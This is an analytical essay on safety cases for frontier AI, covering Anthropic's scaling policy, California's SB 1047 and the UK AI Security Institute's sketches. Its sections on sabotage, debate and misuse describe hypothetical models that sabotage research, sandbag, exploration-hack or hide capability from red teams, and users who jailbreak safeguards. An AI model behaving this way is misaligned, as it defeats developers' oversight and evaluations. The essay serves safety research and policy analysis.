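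A model that has crossed a threshold, or might have, needs stronger safeguards and a second report, the Safeguards Report, which makes an affirmative case that the safeguards satisfy the policy. For deployment, Anthropic must show, among other things, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it will fix any breach quickly. It must also specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. If it cannot make this case either, it restricts deployment and further training. It could use temporary measures that give the same assurance, but in the worst case it would withdraw the model or delete its weights.

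The affirmative case replaced the fixed tests of 2023. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or lead to too much caution, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval between routine assessments from three months to six, saying that three months had left too little time to improve the tests. It also changed its response to early signs of self-replication from stronger safeguards to more testing.

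These reasons are plausible, but the change made the policy harder for outsiders to enforce. Anyone with access to the model could check whether it passed half of a list of tasks, but deciding whether a threshold is "sufficiently far away" takes judgement, so the result depends much more on who decides. Buhl and colleagues describe the same trade-off when they compare safety cases with specific rules.

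### Three sketches for a more dangerous model

The 2024 policy kept a version of the 2023 idea for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic expected to require a "strong affirmative case" about the risk that such models pursue misaligned goals (ones their developers did not intend). The same page links to the October 2023 preprint by Bengio and colleagues. Anthropic put off the details of the requirement until models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

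A month later, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which explores what such a case might contain. The sketches concern a hypothetical model capable of sabotage, such as corrupting the research meant to make it safe.

The first sketch relies on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers would use it to argue that the model is not planning sabotage. The argument would succeed only if their tools could reliably recognise such plans, including kinds nobody had seen before. Wasil and colleagues had already noted that interpretability research was not yet good enough for this.

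The sketch on AI control argues instead that monitoring and other restrictions would prevent serious harm even if the model attempted sabotage. A red team can test this by making a model attack the restrictions as cleverly as possible. The argument assumes that the red team's attacks are at least as good as those the model would devise on its own, and that the model did not hide any of its ability during testing.

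In the remaining sketch, Anthropic would analyse the incentives in training and argue that they gave the model no reason to become a saboteur. That argument leaves open whether the model was trustworthy before that training, and whether good behaviour learned in training carries over to unfamiliar situations.

These are only parts of a safety case. They are useful mainly because they set out in advance what someone would have to establish. A developer that waits until a valuable model is ready for release has more reason to settle for whatever evidence is available.

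### Who wrote, reviewed and decided

The frameworks also differed in how clearly they assigned responsibility.

| Framework and duty | Trigger | Author | Reviewer | Decision-maker | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: affirmative case | ASL-4, not yet defined | Nobody named | External audits suggested | Nobody named | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
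| OpenAI, 2023: dependable evidence | Critical risk before safeguards | Preparedness team, which reports on all risks | Safety Advisory Group; outside auditors at intervals OpenAI chooses | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | The same people |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: safety case | No capability level assigned | Nobody named | Red team tests the safeguards; nobody named for the case | Nobody named | Google DeepMind; no procedure given |
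| Anthropic, 2024: Capability Report | Notably more capable model | Anthropic | Internal teams and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust |
| Anthropic, 2024: Safeguards Report | Threshold crossed or not ruled out | Anthropic | Internal teams and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, in consultation with the Trust |

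All three companies could change their rules without anyone else's permission. Anthropic consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, on changes to its policy, but the board approves them. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, and promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

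OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could not block a decision. OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and could act without it. The board could reverse the leadership's decisions. OpenAI also planned independent audits of its evaluations, though its worked examples added the condition that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

Anthropic's 2024 reports do best on the four tests. They use evidence to conclude that a model is below a threshold or has adequate safeguards, which Anthropic takes to mean acceptable risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, can refuse to deploy the model. The reports are weakest on independent review. Anthropic planned to ask outside experts for comments, but would generally use them only to improve its methods later. For "high-stakes issues", it would "likely" ask before deciding. It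 also promised a yearly third-party review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

### Promises about future models

Except for the Capability Report, these duties applied to capability levels that no model had reached at the time. In October 2024, Anthropic still rated all its models as suitable for ASL-2 safeguards. Google DeepMind expected to implement its framework well before the risks materialised, and OpenAI required dependable evidence at the top level of its scale.

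There were reasonable arguments for limiting the commitments this way. Few people would want a safety case for a chess program, and the IDAIS signatories in Venice did not ask for one below their early-warning threshold. Nobody knew how to write a convincing affirmative case for a model capable of sabotage, so a firm requirement in 2023 would have had little content.

A developer that has to write a safety case only after a model crosses a threshold will never have to write one if its tests miss the dangerous capability. The argument that a model is still below the threshold is therefore the most important one for current models. Of the three companies, only Anthropic required it in writing as an affirmative case. The companies also had plenty of time to revise their commitments before they had to meet them.

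## California's SB 1047 and the positive safety determination, 2024

The Seoul commitments and the company frameworks were voluntary. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a bill that would have written a version of the inability argument into California law. Senate Bill 1047 would have let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that its model lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Legislators removed this option in June and passed a much-altered bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill, dated from 7 February to 3 September.

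### What a developer had to determine

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (the same figure as in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary example) and those likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much computation, so the bill applied mainly to models that nobody had built yet.

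Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability meant that someone could use the model to bring about one of these harms, and that the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

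- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The developer also had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety", which the bill did not quantify, and allow for changes people might make to the trained model, such as training it further, giving it tools, removing its safeguards or combining it with other software. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

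A developer had two opportunities to make the determination. Before training, when there was no model to test, it could do so by comparison if the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a non-covered model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or another model that already had a positive determination. It then had to submit a certificate to the state under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for its conclusion.

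The comparison was a rather weak test. Those benchmarks measured general performance, and a model trained mostly on biology might do badly on them and still help someone design a pathogen. Developers could also have cleared each new model by comparing it with one that had been cleared the same way.

The developer could also make the determination after training, once it had tested the finished model. If the results supported a positive determination, the developer had to certify the basis for that determination, along with the test methods and results. It had up to 30 days after releasing the model to do so, so the public could have had the model for a month before the state received the argument that it was safe.

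A developer that could not make the determination could still go ahead, but with more duties. It had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and certify its compliance every year. It also had to write a "safety and security protocol" giving reasonable assurance either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent the listed harms. The protocol had to specify in advance which test results would rule out a hazardous capability. The developer was supposed to refrain from training or releasing the model only if an "unreasonable risk" of such harm remained.

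In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the positive safety determination was an inability argument, and the protocol let a developer rely on a control argument instead.

A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. But a risk was foreseeable only if another developer of a comparable model, a government body or a recognised standards or testing organisation had identified it by the time of release. A developer that missed a danger nobody had yet described could probably still have relied on its determination.

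### The Frontier Model Division

Developers would have sent their certificates to a new, fee-funded Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology. The division would also have written safety guidance, accredited private organisations to certify that developers followed it, published anonymised reports of safety incidents, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

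The bill gave the Frontier Model Division no power to reject a positive safety determination. It required the division to review only the annual reports, which came from developers that had not made a determination. Officials could presumably have read the certificates of positive safety determinations and told the Attorney General about a bad one, but the bill did not require anyone to check them.

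The Attorney General had to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. A court could fine the developer up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for a later violation. It could order the developer to delete the model only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### From determination to exemption

The version of 20 March, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed for a hearing in April, still used the term "positive safety determination". In the version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), legislators renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and authorised developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to consider it. The new name seems more accurate, because a developer could have earned an exemption from some duties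 just by comparing expected benchmark scores, which would hardly have established that its model was safe.

The California Legislature's 5 June version made larger changes. A covered model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The new version also dropped the clause about models with similar performance. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of AI regulation complained that a law limited to the largest and best-financed models would be weaker and become outdated sooner.

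The June version also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and added that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that claimed the exemption by an honest mistake could avoid liability for the error by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and taking the model out of operation until the developer met the other requirements.

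The exemption was dropped from the bill by the end of June. Ahead of its hearing on 18 June, the Assembly committee proposed abolishing the exemption, partly because of an objection from the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber described a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could not know until they had trained and tested it.

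The Chamber was right that a developer cannot test a model before it exists, but wrong that the bill stopped the developer from training one. The developer could take on the other duties, train the model, and claim the exemption afterwards if the tests supported it. The committee still found the timing confusing. It also thought that a bill which assumed very large models were inherently risky should not exempt some of them from nearly all its requirements.

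Alongside the repeal, the committee proposed a stricter requirement. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from a private auditor, accredited by the Frontier Model Division, before using or releasing a covered model. Because the same amendments banned any release that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the auditor might have had to judge the risk as well as the paperwork. This was the closest the bill came to requiring prior approval from an outsider, although the approval would not have come from a public authority. The final text omitted the certificate requirement.

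### The August amendments and the final text

Wiener's amendments of 15 August changed the bill again. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that he had removed the criminal penalties for perjury and the planned Frontier Model Division, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a long-established common-law standard. The final text passed the Assembly on 28 August and the Senate a day later. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, but LegiScan's *Comments* recorded 29 to 9 for the final text.

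| | February | 5 June | Committee proposal, 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption | Abolished | None |
| Newly trained models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | As on 5 June; division can change the computing figure from 2027 | As on 5 June; state agency can change the computing figure from 2027 |
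| Standard | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the division | Copy to the division | Copy to the division | Redacted copy published and sent to the Attorney General |
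| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | "As appropriate" | Certificate before release from 2028 | Yearly audit from 2026 |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care moved the bill further from a safety case, which sets objectives for outcomes. A developer that runs the best available tests may have taken reasonable care, but if those tests are poor, it cannot give reasonable assurance that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

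The final text kept one rule about outcomes, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that the bill's restriction on risky use covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use. The final text addressed this by also requiring developers to assess a model before using it internally for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

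The bill still created a Board of Frontier Models, which would approve regulations and guidance written by California's Government Operations Agency. These would cover the computing thresholds, how audits were conducted and ways to prevent unreasonable risk. The board would have no role in decisions about individual models.

The Attorney General lost much of the power to seek fines. The large penalties now applied only from 2026, and only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Skipping tests would not by itself have led to these penalties. They were now calculated as a percentage of only the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

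The Attorney General's position improved in one respect, at least on paper. The February version allowed injunctions only after harm or in the face of imminent danger, but the final text dropped that condition for injunctions. The Attorney General could perhaps have asked a court to stop a developer that had released a model without a safety protocol, even if nobody had been hurt.

### Certifying that a capability is absent

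Supporters and opponents of the bill argued about whether a developer could honestly certify that a model had no hazardous capability. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's sponsors pointed out that many leading developers already tested for dangerous capabilities. They wrote that a developer could release a covered model as open source if it did the tests and reasonably determined that the model had no highly hazardous capabilities.

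Bengio and colleagues had already argued that tests cannot reliably show this, and showing it is harder still if the model may be modified later. OpenAI had stated that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the Assembly committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). The committee compared this with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's training data, about 65 million times as much.

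The original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned versions until someone had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations fine-tuning them, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over such a range. A small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests, even if it adds no new capability, and the developer had to allow for the removal of safeguards.

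These are good reasons to distrust a determination for a model that is close to a dangerous capability, but they are less convincing for one that is far below it. Under the February bill, a developer in doubt was supposed to accept the other duties rather than certify what it did not know, so the determination sorted models by risk. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the exemption on roughly these grounds and argues that removing it made the bill more costly without improving safety.

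If a developer wrongly concluded that a model was harmless, the exemption would have released the developer from the duties most useful for correcting the mistake, such as keeping a way to shut the model down. The developer also had a financial interest in reaching that conclusion. The committee began its analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Keeping the exemption and having an independent body check the developer's conclusion would have addressed both concerns, but neither the February nor the June version did this.

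### Whether the bill required a safety case

The February version of the bill required something fairly close to a safety case. It does best on the first of the four tests, because a developer making a positive safety determination claimed that its model had no hazardous capability, and the protocol had to support a claim that risk was under control. It partly passes the second. The developer had to give its test results and the basis for its determination, and had to state in the protocol beforehand which results would be sufficient. But the bill did not require a structured argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion, and a comparison of expected benchmark scores could be enough.

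Independent review was weak, since the division did not have to examine determinations and the protocol needed outside audits only "as appropriate". The first version mostly fails the fourth test, because the developer's duties depended on the determination, but the developer decided whether to release the model, and a court could intervene only later.

The final text does worse on the first two tests and better on the third. It required the developer to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and to sign a yearly statement that it had complied with the law, instead of certifying that a hazardous capability was absent. The yearly statement implied that the risk was acceptable, because releasing a model with an unreasonable risk would have been a violation. The developer also had to assess the risk that its protocol would prove insufficient and keep records detailed enough for others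 to repeat its tests, but it no longer had to name the results that would count as a pass.

The yearly audit made oversight more independent. The auditor would see unredacted material, and the developer would publish a redacted report. But the audit covered compliance with the law and could take place after the model was in use. The first compliance statement was due within 30 days after first use or release, the same deadline as for the February certificate.

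SB 1047 did not require a safety case in the sense used in the nuclear and offshore industries. In the February, June and final versions of the bill, developers judged their own models and did not need an official's approval to release them. The Assembly committee said the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The version that reached the governor can fairly be described as imposing a legal duty to assess and document severe risks.

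### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Legislators had made the bill more vulnerable to this criticism in June by adding the cost threshold and deleting the clause on similar performance, though that clause would not have covered most small specialised models either.

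He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was deployed in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is reasonable for some kinds of harm, but less so for the kinds the bill covered. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot, and the developer does not choose what its users will try.

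Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked an empirical basis, in particular an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not discuss self-assessment, reasonable care or the audits. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He accepted that California might have to regulate alone if Congress did not act, provided it relied on "empirical evidence and science".

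## The UK AI Security Institute's research on safety cases, from August 2024

In August 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced a research programme on how to write safety cases for frontier AI. It planned to produce safety case sketches, which are partial or hypothetical cases that show what argument and evidence a real one would need. AISI has no legal power to require safety cases.

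### A hub for sketches

AISI wanted to act as a "hub" for this research. Its staff would write sketches, support similar work at companies and non-profits, and look for flaws in the results. It had already begun collaborating with two unnamed frontier developers and several research groups. Apollo Research would work on tests that use a model's internals, Redwood Research on AI control, and the Centre for the Governance of AI on the kinds of evidence a case could use.

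AISI thought that, for the most severe risks, tests of dangerous capabilities were enough for the models of 2024, because they were too weak to cause an irreversible loss of human control. It said that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable models. Practice on weaker models would help, but too many details would be different.

Every known method for measuring or reducing the risks of such models depended on unsolved research problems. Researchers also disagreed about basic questions, such as whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures and whether people, helped by other AI models, could supervise systems more capable than they are. AISI saw this disagreement as a reason to start early, because critics could find faults in a published sketch and researchers could then work on them.

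AISI also wanted the sketches to be detailed, even if the writers had to guess. For example, a sketch that relies on a red team should specify whether the team is allowed to keep trying new attacks on the same model. Detailed guesses make an argument easier to check but harder to apply to another system, so it planned to combine sketches with templates, which developers fill in for their own models.

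### Arguing that a model cannot help attackers

The programme's first major output, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), describes how a developer could use an inability argument to show that releasing a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues chose this kind of argument because it is the simplest and the one developers were already making.

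The developer first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it lists "risk models", each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model does not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up.

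The developer then chooses safe tasks that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a target system. These are easy to score automatically. Finally, the developer runs the exercises in several set-ups, such as a person chatting to the model or the model working alone with software tools, and shows that the scores stay below a threshold.

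Ideally, the developer sets the threshold using experiments that show how well people at each skill level do without the model. It also needs evidence that the testers brought out the model's best performance. Under the most demanding standard, the testers would keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brought little gain. Independent reviewers would then read the records of individual runs.

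Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model does badly on. A hostile government might have a secret collection of software vulnerabilities and use it to train the model better than the testers could. The model might also deliberately underperform ("sandbagging"), although Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this.

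The weakest assumption is probably that the developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with anything worse. People usually learn simple skills before difficult ones, but a model need not. It might fail a beginner's exercises and still be very good at writing thousands of convincing phishing messages. Goemans and colleagues want experts to check the list of risk models, and say that judging whether such an analysis is complete is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

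Novel attacks are harder still, because nobody can list them in advance. For these, the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. These measures are evidence that the developer would respond to a new kind of attack, but they do not show that the model cannot help with one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the response might come too late and would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. They add that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

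They also decided not to put a number on acceptable risk, because they thought connecting test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a level of rigour that nobody could yet achieve. A regulator could not use this template to determine whether a model met a limit like the 1 in 100,000 in Wasil and colleagues' examples.

### From a company framework to a decision

AISI published two more papers in early 2025. The first, dated 28 January in AISI's list of safety case papers, sketches a control argument, which relies on monitoring and other restrictions. The second, from February, is more general and presents safety cases as a "scalable approach" to frontier AI safety.

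Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain the general argument for safety cases in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* By the time of the paper, developers had published more than 11 safety frameworks. A safety case would show whether a model meets its developer's framework, so the case's top claim would be that the model is safe as the framework defines it.

The writer sends the case to a red team, which either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. The company keeps using the case after release. For example, if someone posts a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) on social media, the staff who respond can check whether the case already allows for it. They may find that the existing safeguards are good enough or need improving.

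The evidence would depend on the framework, but much of it would come from capability tests. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues did not know how far developers could rely on these tests. They also did not know how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, or how well test results carry over to other situations. They were optimistic that writing sketches of safety cases would help to answer these questions.

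This approach depends on the framework's conditions being strict enough, because a company could write an excellent case that its model meets a lax standard. It also depends on who reviews the case. The developer may send it to an outside red team, but the scheme does not require this, and its proposers thought safety cases were most useful for internal decisions at the time.

### An alignment case built on debate

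The institute's May 2025 paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), is about a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent could do serious harm, and people cannot easily check its work. It might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The top claim of the safety case is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

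The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides who is right. The developer rewards the systems based on that decision. A judge who would have missed an error may recognise it once the other system points it out, so honesty should be the best strategy. In Buhl and colleagues' version, one debater breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

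The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. The developer keeps training the agent while it is in use, so its error rate never rises above a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

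The fourth claim is plausible only because the setting is restricted. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing one to two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, as if the agent had planned it.

If, for example, the agent took 20,000 actions in a session and ε were 0.1%, it could take 20 harmful actions. The developer would have to show that no 20 actions could together cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues recognise that an agent that could do irreparable damage in a single step would need a different argument.

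The developer also holds several debates about each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate independently missed one flawed paper in ten, all three debates in a set of three would miss only one in a thousand. But debates between versions of the same model may well miss the same flaws, so the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten.

The evidence for the first two claims would include mathematical proofs. One would show that debaters with realistic computing power can argue well enough, and another that a debate reaches nearly the same answer as a judge who considered every argument and counterargument, which is infeasible in practice. The developer would also need trial debates to find out whether human judges make systematic mistakes.

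Earlier research had found that a dishonest debater can sometimes win with an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues believed that their version of debate avoids this problem, provided that small errors in the debaters' probabilities do not change the final answer. They had no evidence yet that this condition holds, and left the box for that evidence blank in their diagram.

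The biggest weakness is in the first claim. Training can reinforce only the strategies that a model tries. A model might avoid trying certain strong counterarguments to keep people from learning of them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. The developer would see the scores level off and wrongly conclude that the debaters were playing their best.

To rule this out, the developer needs evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues suggest, among other ideas, training another model to predict how much more reward the debaters could gain by trying new strategies. They call the lack of a reliable method "a major gap" and do not think the sketch can support a strong safety case yet.

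### Safeguards against misuse

The last of these papers, which AISI posted in June 2025, is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It covers a model that already has a dangerous capability, so the developer can no longer make an inability argument. The paper describes how the developer could instead argue that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The threshold is a limit on expected harm, such as deaths per year, but the paper does not give it a value. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one way to connect red-teaming results to release decisions.

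The attacker in the example is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices can cause large-scale harm only by working at it for at least two weeks. The developer has trained its AI assistant to refuse dangerous requests and uses other models to screen questions and answers. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and updates its models every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks.

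First, the developer measures how much these safeguards slow an attacker down. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get useful answers to them. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from a model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer that shows how many requests they got answered in a given time.

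During this test, the developer adds a time penalty rather than banning red-teamers, because bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get round the identity checks.

The developer then converts the delay into an estimate of risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. Let *f*(*t*) describe how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The expected yearly harm is

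R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, and it must stay below T.

Safeguards change p(t) by making each stage of the attack take longer. An attacker who can use Q answers a day needs r/Q days to use r answers from an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them.

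Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. The other figures here are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose an attack requires 90 answers, so it takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If getting round the safeguards adds a day per answer, the attack takes 120 days. Suppose also that ten novices try each year, that half would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120, that 5% of those who finish succeed, and that each success kills 1,000 people.

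The expected number of deaths a year is then 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 250 with the unprotected assistant, and 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 25 with the protected one. If 1% of the novices who persist for 120 days would have succeeded without any assistant, 5 deaths a year would be expected anyway. The protected assistant adds the other 20, and the developer may release it only if T is higher than 20.

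If 10% of novices rather than 5% would persist for 120 days, the added risk doubles to 40. No red team can measure this percentage, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate it. That makes it one of the two weakest parts of the argument, along with the estimate of how many people will try. The model also assumes that the number of attempts is the same with and without the assistant, although a helpful assistant might encourage more people to try.

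Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose cautious versions of them. They add that overly cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. About six months earlier, Goemans and colleagues had avoided numerical thresholds for much the same reason. The model seems more useful for finding which assumptions matter most than for deciding whether a risk is just above or below T.

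The developer also has to keep the risk down after release by continuing to red-team the assistant. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary. To test it, they simulated the sudden discovery of a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In their simulation, the risk took three months to exceed T because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans.

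If the month starts when the developer identifies the problem, as the wording of the safety case suggests, the developer has two months to notice the jailbreak. It would miss the deadline if attackers kept the jailbreak secret for longer. If an attack takes only days, the developer would have too little time even if it discovered the jailbreak immediately. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks to future research.

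The rest of the case depends heavily on expert opinion. Experts must agree that the developer has studied the only route by which the assistant could raise the risk above T. The developer must also show that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That claim would fail if a capable group stole the model's weights, so the case needs a separate argument about security.

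### The objection from safety engineers

The AI researchers' version of the safety case has also influenced international work. According to Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, both rely on the 2024 papers led by Clymer and Buhl to define "safety case". They think this version now differs too much from the original.

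Critics point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods. This part of the critique is persuasive, and it applies even to an otherwise good safety case sketch.

Some of their objections concern AISI's own papers. They note that the cyber template's claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. They are right, and the omission matters because an explicit argument would have required AISI to explain why a plan for responding to attacks shows that the risk is acceptable. They also criticise the February 2025 paper for treating pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, as the subject of a separate safety case, when decisions at each stage affect the others.

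They are also sceptical of the "risk case" that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues wanted outside experts to write against a system. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which had been invented as a replacement for safety cases. Its decision is a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether having both documents would help with AI, where the developer has a strong commercial interest in the result.

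Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start by listing hazards long before release, then eliminate those they can, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk. In one of their examples, a developer cannot remove every fact relevant to weapons of mass destruction from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because such training is imperfect, the developer adds a further safeguard and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

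British safety law requires a company to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this rule could help with risks of human extinction, where the harm seems infinite and even a tiny probability looks unacceptable. But the rule works only if someone first puts a finite value on the harm. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing its probability, so the company would never be allowed to stop reducing the risk.

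The best reply to the critique is that engineers understand engines much better than anyone understands frontier models. Aircraft engineers can predict quite well how a design decision will affect safety, but AI developers often cannot predict a model's capabilities before training and testing it, so their safety arguments have to rely more on tests. Goemans and colleagues had already written in 2024 that the wider literature on safety cases "does not necessarily transfer well" to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on such unpredictable systems.

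The critique also fits some of the papers better than others. It fits the cyber template, which is mostly about testing a finished model. The misuse example covers the period after release in some detail but covers training only briefly. The debate sketch is almost entirely about training, and Buhl and colleagues call it the first to use theory about training methods as its main evidence. Feakins and colleagues' own model argument covers every stage from development to monitoring after release, but its evidence comes from existing AI safety research. It would make a safety case more complete without supplying the evidence that AISI's researchers say is missing.

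### Whether the work deserves priority

People close to this research disagree about how much of it is worth doing. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should collect evidence instead. The worry is that writing a safety case could give the researchers themselves false assurance. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have little effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks safety researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which companies and governments would accept costly precautions.

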